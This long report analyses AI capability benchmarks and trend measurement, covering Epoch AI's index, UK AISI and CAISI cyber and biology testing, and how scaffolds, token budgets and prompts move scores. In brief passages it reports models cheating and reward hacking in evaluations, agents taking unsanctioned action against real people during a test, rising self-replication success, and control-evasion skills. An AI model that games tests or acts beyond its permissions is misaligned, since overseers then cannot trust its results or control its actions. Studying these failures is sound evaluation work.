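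The April 2024 date is odd, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September of that year. Even the interval for the break, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before then. The method probably explains this, because it fits two lines that have to meet and so cannot reproduce a jump. In the September 2026 data, record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and models without reasoning by 6, and the line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, these two lines cross in about February 2024. A jump in September 2024 followed by faster progress would therefore produce a break in the spring, even if nothing had changed then.

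Ho and colleagues had found a similar speed-up, by a factor of 1.95, in earlier data. When they tested their detection method on simulated progress with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detection as a warning to look for other evidence.

The trend has passed one small test since then. Epoch AI fitted the line for reasoning models to releases up to June 2026. The line gives 165.6 for 10 September, with a 90% interval from 162.2 to 171.2 for the next record. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which was out by then, scored 166. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now lead the index. The line gives about 170 for 1 January 2027.

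### An average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, averaging a model's scores on a chosen set of tests. There were ten tests in mid-2026, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The company runs the tests itself, so it doesn't have to fill gaps with scores from developers. Anyone can recompute the average, and adding models to the index doesn't change the scores of those already in it.

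Averages are hard to compare when the set of tests changes, as it does between versions of the index. Suppose a model scores 95%, 80% and 35% on three tests, for an average of 70%. If the operator replaces the easiest test with a new one on which the model scores 20%, its average drops to 45%. A chart that joined the two versions would show a large drop in ability, even though the model had not changed. To avoid this, the operator needs a bridge run, which scores the same models on both versions. ECI handles a new test by estimating its difficulty, but this still requires models scored on both old and new tests.

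An average also weights every percentage point equally. In the logistic model, a rise from 88% to 95% on a test reflects about the same gain in capability as a rise from 27% to 50%. The average counts the second rise more than three times as much, so it understates progress on tests close to saturation.

Indices use different methods to weight their tests. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, with weights based on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks. ECI's weights come from the fit, which gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models clearly. This means Epoch AI doesn't have to choose the weights, but it makes it harder for readers to see why a model got its score.

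In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, while ECI had Astra two points ahead. The intervals for recent frontier models extend about three points either way, so the two results are consistent.

### Gaps, borrowed scores and uneven models

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The gaps are not random, which makes them matter more. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores there fall on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that this leads the method to overestimate how difficult these benchmarks are. Sparse results can also leave a model's position very uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

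Epoch AI fits all ECI scores together, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in the analysis of models up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September 2026 data. Changes in method may have contributed. Aigazine reported that ECI used to score a model's configurations separately and now uses its best result across all settings.

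Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, especially on older benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked results that make their models look good. To limit the effect, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which also publish unflattering scores. If all the scores on a benchmark are too high by a similar amount, this mostly lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty, but if only one developer's scores are too high, its models rise in the index. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so the index may understate how far these models are behind the frontier.

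Borrowed scores also come from different test settings. Epoch AI tried to reproduce one benchmark result and got a different score over 16 runs. It could not determine exactly why, because publishers of scores often leave out the prompt and other settings.

The choice of benchmarks shapes what "general capability" means. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Cybersecurity is almost absent from the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch AI added 34 benchmarks to build a separate cybersecurity index.

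A single number describes models with uneven abilities poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in scores. One is close to ECI, and the other separates models that are strong in coding but weak in vision and maths. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall, and Lee gives it a record 170 on maths benchmarks, but it scores 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

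Epoch AI's separate scores for maths and software engineering can't show which field is advancing faster, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on both scales. The gain between those two models is therefore 20 points in each field.

### Whether every point is the same size

Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this equality comes from the formula, not from the models. The logistic curve makes a step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a step from 50% to 88% worth two. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give these steps different sizes. If each benchmark can have a differently shaped curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

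Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives almost the same chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. But ranks would be a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a developer could make them rise faster by splitting one advance into a hundred small releases. Lewis argues that ECI has a similar weakness, because people design benchmarks to separate current models, so the scale changes along with the models it measures.

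The apparent acceleration of 2024 is Lewis's main example. Many new benchmarks appeared from that year on, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of reasoning models. If the index shifted towards these skills just as models acquired them, general capability would seem to accelerate even if it had risen steadily. Lewis finds that the slopes of the newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times those of the older ones, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. METR's suite has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones, so the acceleration in time horizons may have the same cause. If it does, it doesn't confirm the acceleration in ECI. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such break, shows no acceleration.

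The objection also applies to the shape of progress. ECI rises in a nearly straight line while time horizons rise exponentially, yet the two measures largely agree. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. Whether AI is improving steadily or exponentially depends on which scale one takes as capability, and one can't determine that from the scores.

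The best reply to Lewis is to make a narrower claim. Under the model, a rise in ECI multiplies the odds of success on any one benchmark by e^(α × rise), where α is the benchmark's slope. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, 6 points multiply the odds by about 3.5 and 14 points multiply them by about 19. Acceleration then means that the odds of success on a given test began to grow faster. This claim doesn't require a unit of intelligence, and anyone can check it by giving the same test to models from before and after the change. Lewis's answer is that the odds of answering questions are still not the ability people care about. That is true, but it is only an objection to extending the claim beyond the tests.

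The reply is weaker against the possibility that the mix of tests shifted. Ruling that out would take a fixed set of tests that separates models well both before and after 2024, and saturation makes such sets rare. The maths index doesn't rule it out, since only one of its main benchmarks dates from before 2024. WeirdML comes closest to such a set, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and it allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers. The evidence for acceleration is fairly strong in those fields but weak for AI capability in general.

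### Claims that need only order

Claims about acceleration, "steady progress" or "the biggest leap since GPT-4" require a scale on which equal distances represent equal differences in capability. Claims that one model is better than another, or that a model set a record, require only the order of the models. Some claims about time also require only the order. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. That would remain true if parts of the scale were stretched or squeezed, but it describes the timing of releases and doesn't show how much better each new leader was.

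An analyst can also express the gap between two models in months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier. Researchers have similarly used the index to date the models in academic papers. Such figures depend on ranking the models correctly. Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the frontier passed those two values in December 2025 and April 2026. The lag could therefore be anything from under three months to about seven, before allowing for uncertainty in the frontier models' scores.

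## Government testing programmes that publish trends

Epoch AI takes many of the scores behind its index from developers and leaderboards. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States, rely mainly on tests they run themselves. Some of these tests use private tasks or versions of models that the public can't use. AISI is a research organisation within the UK government's science and technology department, and CAISI is a centre at NIST.

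### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was its first public analysis of the results and draws on research on more than 30 models. It covers chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, autonomous work, skills that could help a model evade human control, developers' safeguards, and effects on society. These are some of its main figures:

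| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person over an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | 42% (mid-2025) |
| 50% time horizon on cyber tasks | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
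| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to get round safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that is 60% above the experts scores about 61%. On the chemistry questions, the experts scored 48%. They had doctorates or equivalent professional experience. AISI used more than 280 private questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry.

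For cyber tasks, AISI instead estimates how much experience a person would need. An apprentice has one to three years of experience according to the glossary, but less than one year according to the executive summary, so it is unclear what skill level the 50% represents. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one of the expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

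Each model attempts each task ten times unless a caption gives a different number. AISI averages the success rates over all tasks and calculates the standard error as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and s = 0.4, the standard error is 4 percentage points. This formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If AISI's tasks fall into families of similar tasks, as METR's do, the error bars are too narrow.

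The charts connect the best scores so far, so their lines can never fall. Random error also pushes the lines upwards, because a lucky score can set a record that later scores can't lower. A rise from 10% to 50% is much too large to be luck, but some of the smaller steps may be.

In its charts, AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. If the later versions were better, the early points are too high and the trend is too flat, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges.

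The report's best-known finding is that the cyber time horizon was doubling about every eight months. AISI used METR's method but took task lengths from experts' estimates. It described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter.

### Newer estimates

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of posts in late November 2026 did not include a second one. New trend results have come out in separate posts, which name the models.

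In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a new doubling time of 4.7 months at an 80% success rate, estimated that February. The earlier figure of eight months had applied at both 50% and 80%. Removing any single model kept the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The drop from eight months may not be entirely due to progress speeding up between the two estimates, because the new one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the Trends Report goes back further, to a period when progress may have been slower.

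Two models released after the February estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. The tests could no longer measure by how much, because only six tasks took people eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI had timed people on over a third of all the tasks, but had only a few human times for the six longest.

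To keep results comparable, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In July, its *More compute, more capability* showed that this limit affected the trend as well as the level. For models from the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. The 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, although 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May.

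Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so giving every model the same token budget hides more of what the newer ones can do. METR's slope barely moved when analysts changed the human times, but this doesn't show that it would hold under a different token budget, because changing the budget changes the test results themselves.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without help. The older ranges were small and undefended. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

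AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

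| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Succeeding in all 12 runs still leaves some doubt about a model's reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do so about one time in twenty. The range is also poorly suited to showing a trend, because it went from unsolved to solved every time, with no intermediate success rates. Cost and time can still distinguish models after success rates reach 100%, and the newer model was more than twice as efficient on both.

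*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several caveats that AISI attached to the result. No security staff or AI defenders responded to the attack, the network was small and unlike those of most organisations, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If all three models had the same error, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models is better evidence than the absolute result. More tokens might raise performance further. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in the time horizon tests.

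### CAISI's fixed test conditions

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, was designed to compare models rather than to find the limits of any one of them. CAISI placed 35 models on a common scale using 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The formula is that of ECI without the slope:

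p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. It gives the chance of solving a single task, not an average score on a whole benchmark. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well, but it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

CAISI reports capability in points, and each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. The gap looks smaller on a whole benchmark, which also includes tasks that are easy for both models or hard for both. On the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%.

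All the models used the same simple scaffold for agent tasks, and the same token budget on each benchmark. The budget counts tokens by type, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 1 million unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens uses 630,000 weighted tokens. That is within the 1 million limit for CAISI's cyber benchmark but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified.

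These rules prevent a model from scoring higher because its tester had better software or let it run longer. Equal weights for the five fields stop the three maths benchmarks from counting for more than the single test of abstract reasoning. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which limits selective reporting, and included two non-public ones, which limits contamination. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the company's model correctly.

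CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models that were only two months old. The findings differ mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek used different benchmarks. CAISI also found that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on science and maths questions, but it was well behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and a private test of converting programs between languages.

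Contamination or tuning for well-known benchmarks could explain this pattern. It could also reflect a real weakness in long agent tasks, since the hacking benchmark is public and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks. Using a fixed scaffold can't show which explanation is right, because the scaffold may suit some models better than others.

CAISI assessed cost separately from capability. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model of similar ability and price, on tasks that both had solved, so that neither would appear cheaper because it stopped early on tasks it failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. The results show what similar work cost at spring 2026 prices, but they cover only one pair of models and so don't establish a trend.

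In July, CAISI used nearly the same method on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its own short cyber tasks, but similar to Opus 4.5 on its cyber ranges, a lag of about seven months. Because the two testers used different tasks, their agreement is good evidence for the four-month lag on short tasks. The longer lag on the ranges suggests that the gap grows with the length of the work.

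### What outsiders can check

Readers of the Trends Report can check very little. AISI did not name the models, so readers cannot compare a point on its charts with the same model's score from METR or Epoch AI, or see which models are missing. The biology and chemistry questions are private, and AISI withheld details of its methods for high-risk tasks. It mostly summarised its elicitation methods, although it has published a separate protocol for elicitation experiments.

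Success rates can also hide problems that only transcripts reveal. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that software bugs can affect agent tests, and that two models with similar success rates may behave very differently. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Readers who see only the success rates can't tell how much of an increase came from honest solutions.

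CAISI is more open. It names the models, and its scaffold and most of its benchmarks are public. Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and repeat much of the test. But the evaluation lists scores for only four of the 35 models behind the common scale, too few to recalculate the scale.

The risks of misuse and contamination are good reasons to keep dangerous tasks secret. Repeating cyber tests can itself be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

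These reasons justify withholding the tasks and some of the methods, but not everything that AISI left out. Publishing a model's name, its token budget or its success rate on "task 37" would rarely help an attacker. AISI said it left out model names because it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Its May 2026 post named models and described the token limit, the number of long tasks and the share with measured human times, so readers could see why the newest estimates were so uncertain. Outsiders can never fully reproduce a trend from private tasks, but AISI could have avoided much of the loss of reproducibility in the Trends Report.

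### Testing without safeguards and before release

Secrecy is easier to justify where an institute can measure something that outsiders can't, such as what a model can do without its public safeguards. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, even if it could have solved it. Suppose an older model can solve 40% of such tasks and refuses none, while a newer one can solve 60% but its public version blocks two in five, regardless of difficulty. Testers with public access would measure 36% for the newer model and conclude that capability had fallen. This distortion of trends in dangerous capabilities grows as safeguards get stronger.

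AISI therefore tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. CAISI did something similar with the US models it compared with GLM-5.2, but disabled only the separate systems that screen inputs and outputs. Those models could still refuse because of their training, so the results may still underestimate their capabilities somewhat. Disabling the screening nonetheless makes comparisons with open-weight models fairer, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without screening. AISI notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that results without safeguards don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

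Early access lets an institute test a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. An institute can also test several versions of one model. The later version of Mythos Preview did better on the cyber ranges than the version AISI tested first, an improvement that a chart with one point per release would not show.

Even with privileged access, AISI often can't fine-tune the models (train them further for a particular task), so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. Outsiders who test the public version may get a lower score than AISI did without knowing whether the cause is the safeguards, a different version of the model or a mistake in the original test.

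An institute could separate these causes by running the released version on the same tasks, with safeguards on and off. CAISI came close to this with ExploitBench, a public benchmark of software exploitation. It measured capability with the screening systems disabled, then gave the public versions ten of the tasks. But in the second test, CAISI recorded how long each model worked before it refused or was blocked, not how many tasks it solved.

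## How test settings move scores

Safeguards are one of many settings that can change a model's score. Researchers measure the effect of these settings by keeping the model and the tasks fixed and varying the elicitation. The effect differs between models, so a setting can change the slope of a trend line as well as its height. A trend line can therefore show apparent progress that came from new settings, or miss real progress because the settings never changed.

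The elicitation gap can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Pimpale and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises METR's 2024 work on agent tasks as finding that elicitation matters much more than model version. Newer experiments don't support such a general rule, because the effects range from almost nothing to nearly 30 points.

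### Scaffolds and tools

Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third makes the model write a full plan before it starts. Starace gave each model three attempts at 139 questions in every scaffold, with reasoning switched off.

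On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart, so a comparison of these two models would depend heavily on the choice of scaffold.

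The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared a set of tools and multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. Much of the gap may therefore come from the tools, but both scaffolds also plan ahead, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same three models were 26, 22 and 28 points, so better models don't necessarily make elicitation less important.

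METR found much smaller effects on its own tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Claude Code and Codex are coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's chart understated the best models because METR didn't run them in Claude Code or Codex, but a correction was later added because METR had run such tests.

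METR's explanation is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more for a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

Scaffolds can still matter. Preliminary measurements suggested that METR was already using the better of its two scaffolds for each model, so the products were compared against a fairly strong baseline. METR's wide intervals could also hide a moderate difference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

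Scores also depend on how much work goes into the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy was 71% with the scaffolds Opus wrote at its lowest reasoning setting and 86% with those it wrote at its highest.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated what scaffolds do to rankings. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

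R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS/s + V_E/(ns))

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT measures how much the differences between models depend on the task, V_MS measures how much they depend on the scaffold, and V_E is the remaining variation. The test uses n tasks and s scaffolds. As n grows, every term divided by n shrinks towards zero, but V_MS/s stays the same. If V_MS equals V_M, the test's reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four, however many tasks it has.

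In the data, benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Reliability was only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.1. The estimates for scaffolds are uncertain because many benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Still, a chart with one scaffold per model is much better evidence about those combinations than about the models.

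### Reasoning settings and token budgets

More reasoning does not reliably help agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared reasoning settings of the same models on nine agent benchmarks, and the higher setting failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar pattern for one model in three scaffolds on two coding benchmarks. Each higher setting made the model write more, but success rates rose unevenly, with plateaus and dips. Accuracy rose smoothly on eight benchmarks of ordinary questions. A tester who wants an agent's best score therefore has to try several settings.

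AISI ran the most systematic experiment on token budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in one scaffold. Each model made ten attempts per task, and in half of them it learned whether its answers were correct. These are the average gains from going beyond the budgets that testers usually allow:

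| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
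| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the experiment used only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget several hundred times larger made almost no difference.

Scores on cyber tasks rise substantially with the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. If each doubling added 4 points, for example, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (4.3 doublings) would add about 17 points.

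A fixed token budget also distorts time horizons, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that when a task takes a human twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1). This helps explain why a larger budget raised AISI's time horizon estimates for cyber tasks so much.

An agent that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that on a benchmark of defensive security investigations, agents often used extra budget to run more searches after they had already missed the key evidence.

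A tester can estimate how a lower budget would affect a score without repeating the test. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends taking finished runs and counting each as a failure if it had not succeeded within the lower budget. The original and recalculated scores come from the same runs, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. The method assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower budget.

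A small experiment gives this assumption some support. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), researchers told an agent that it had 115,000 tokens but let it use 230,000. It passed 4 of 4 runs, compared with 1 of 8 on the same tasks when 115,000 was the actual limit. Showing the agent how many tokens it had left didn't significantly change its pass rate on two tasks, although it did use the count to stop in time.

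### Attempts and feedback

Averaging the results of five attempts at a task makes a score more precise without raising it on average, whereas counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises the score. A model with a 20% chance of success on each of five independent attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of solving the task at least once. Real attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the gain is usually smaller.

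McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total token budget. With ten attempts, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Newer models generally gained less, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

A small token budget tends to hold back newer models more, which makes the measured trend too flat, while allowing only one attempt tends to hold back older models more, which makes it too steep.

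Models can also revise an answer within one attempt. Letting them resubmit raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the latter, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 without it. A programmer can realistically get such feedback by running tests, but someone asking an expert-level question with no answer key can't. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

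### Prompts, temperature and providers

Testers use different prompt wordings and temperatures, even for a simple multiple-choice test. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a score in that range has a standard error of about 3 points, and these differences may be due to chance.

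Larger differences sometimes remain unexplained. For example, Anthropic reported that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI tried to reproduce this result, but its runs averaged 55%.

The provider, the company whose computers run the model, can affect a score more than the prompt does. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. One provider received the wrong reasoning setting from an intermediary, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice.

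Providers tend to make more of these mistakes with new models and fix them over time. An operator that tests an open-weight model in its first week may therefore understate the newest point on its chart.

### How testers search for good settings

Two testers have published elicitation procedures. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* starts with a baseline, so that researchers can tell whether a new prompt or tool helps. They choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot. They then fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try different prompts and scaffolds. They record the changes that didn't help as well as those that did, so that others don't repeat the ones that failed.

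The protocol also guards against tuning on the test. NAAIMES, which bases its advice on AISI's, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. With 100 tasks, a tester might read a model's answers to 4, tune the settings on 72, and use the last 24 once for the final score.

Suppose a tester tries ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 50%. On 100 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, and the tester will report 8 points of improvement that don't exist. Scoring the chosen prompt on fresh tasks removes this bias, but a score from 24 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with many tasks can set aside more of them for the final score.

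METR uses a small development set for tuning and a larger, separate test set:

1. Staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For open-weight models, they look for a provider that runs the model correctly.
2. On the development set, they choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. They run the model six times on each task in the test set, and restart runs when the software breaks.
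4. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacking. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores, a step on which the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily.
5. Staff check whether the model had enough tokens.

METR can plot the score a model would have had at every lower token budget. A jump near the limit suggests that agents are hurrying to submit before their tokens run out. In the Claude Code comparison, the curve for Opus 4.5 had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens. METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

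Neither procedure guarantees equal effort for every model. Starace notes that in its original study, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. If operators put more work into newer models, part of the rise in their charts comes from that work. If they reuse a scaffold built for an older model, they may understate a newer model's capabilities.

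### Separating the budget from the model

Suppose an operator publishes a score of 40% for an old model on a small token budget and, a year later, 65% for a new model on a large budget. If the old model would have scored 55% on the large budget, 15 points of the 25-point rise come from the larger budget and 10 from the newer model.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40%, published | 55%, from a bridge run |
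| New model | 45%, if tested | 65%, published |

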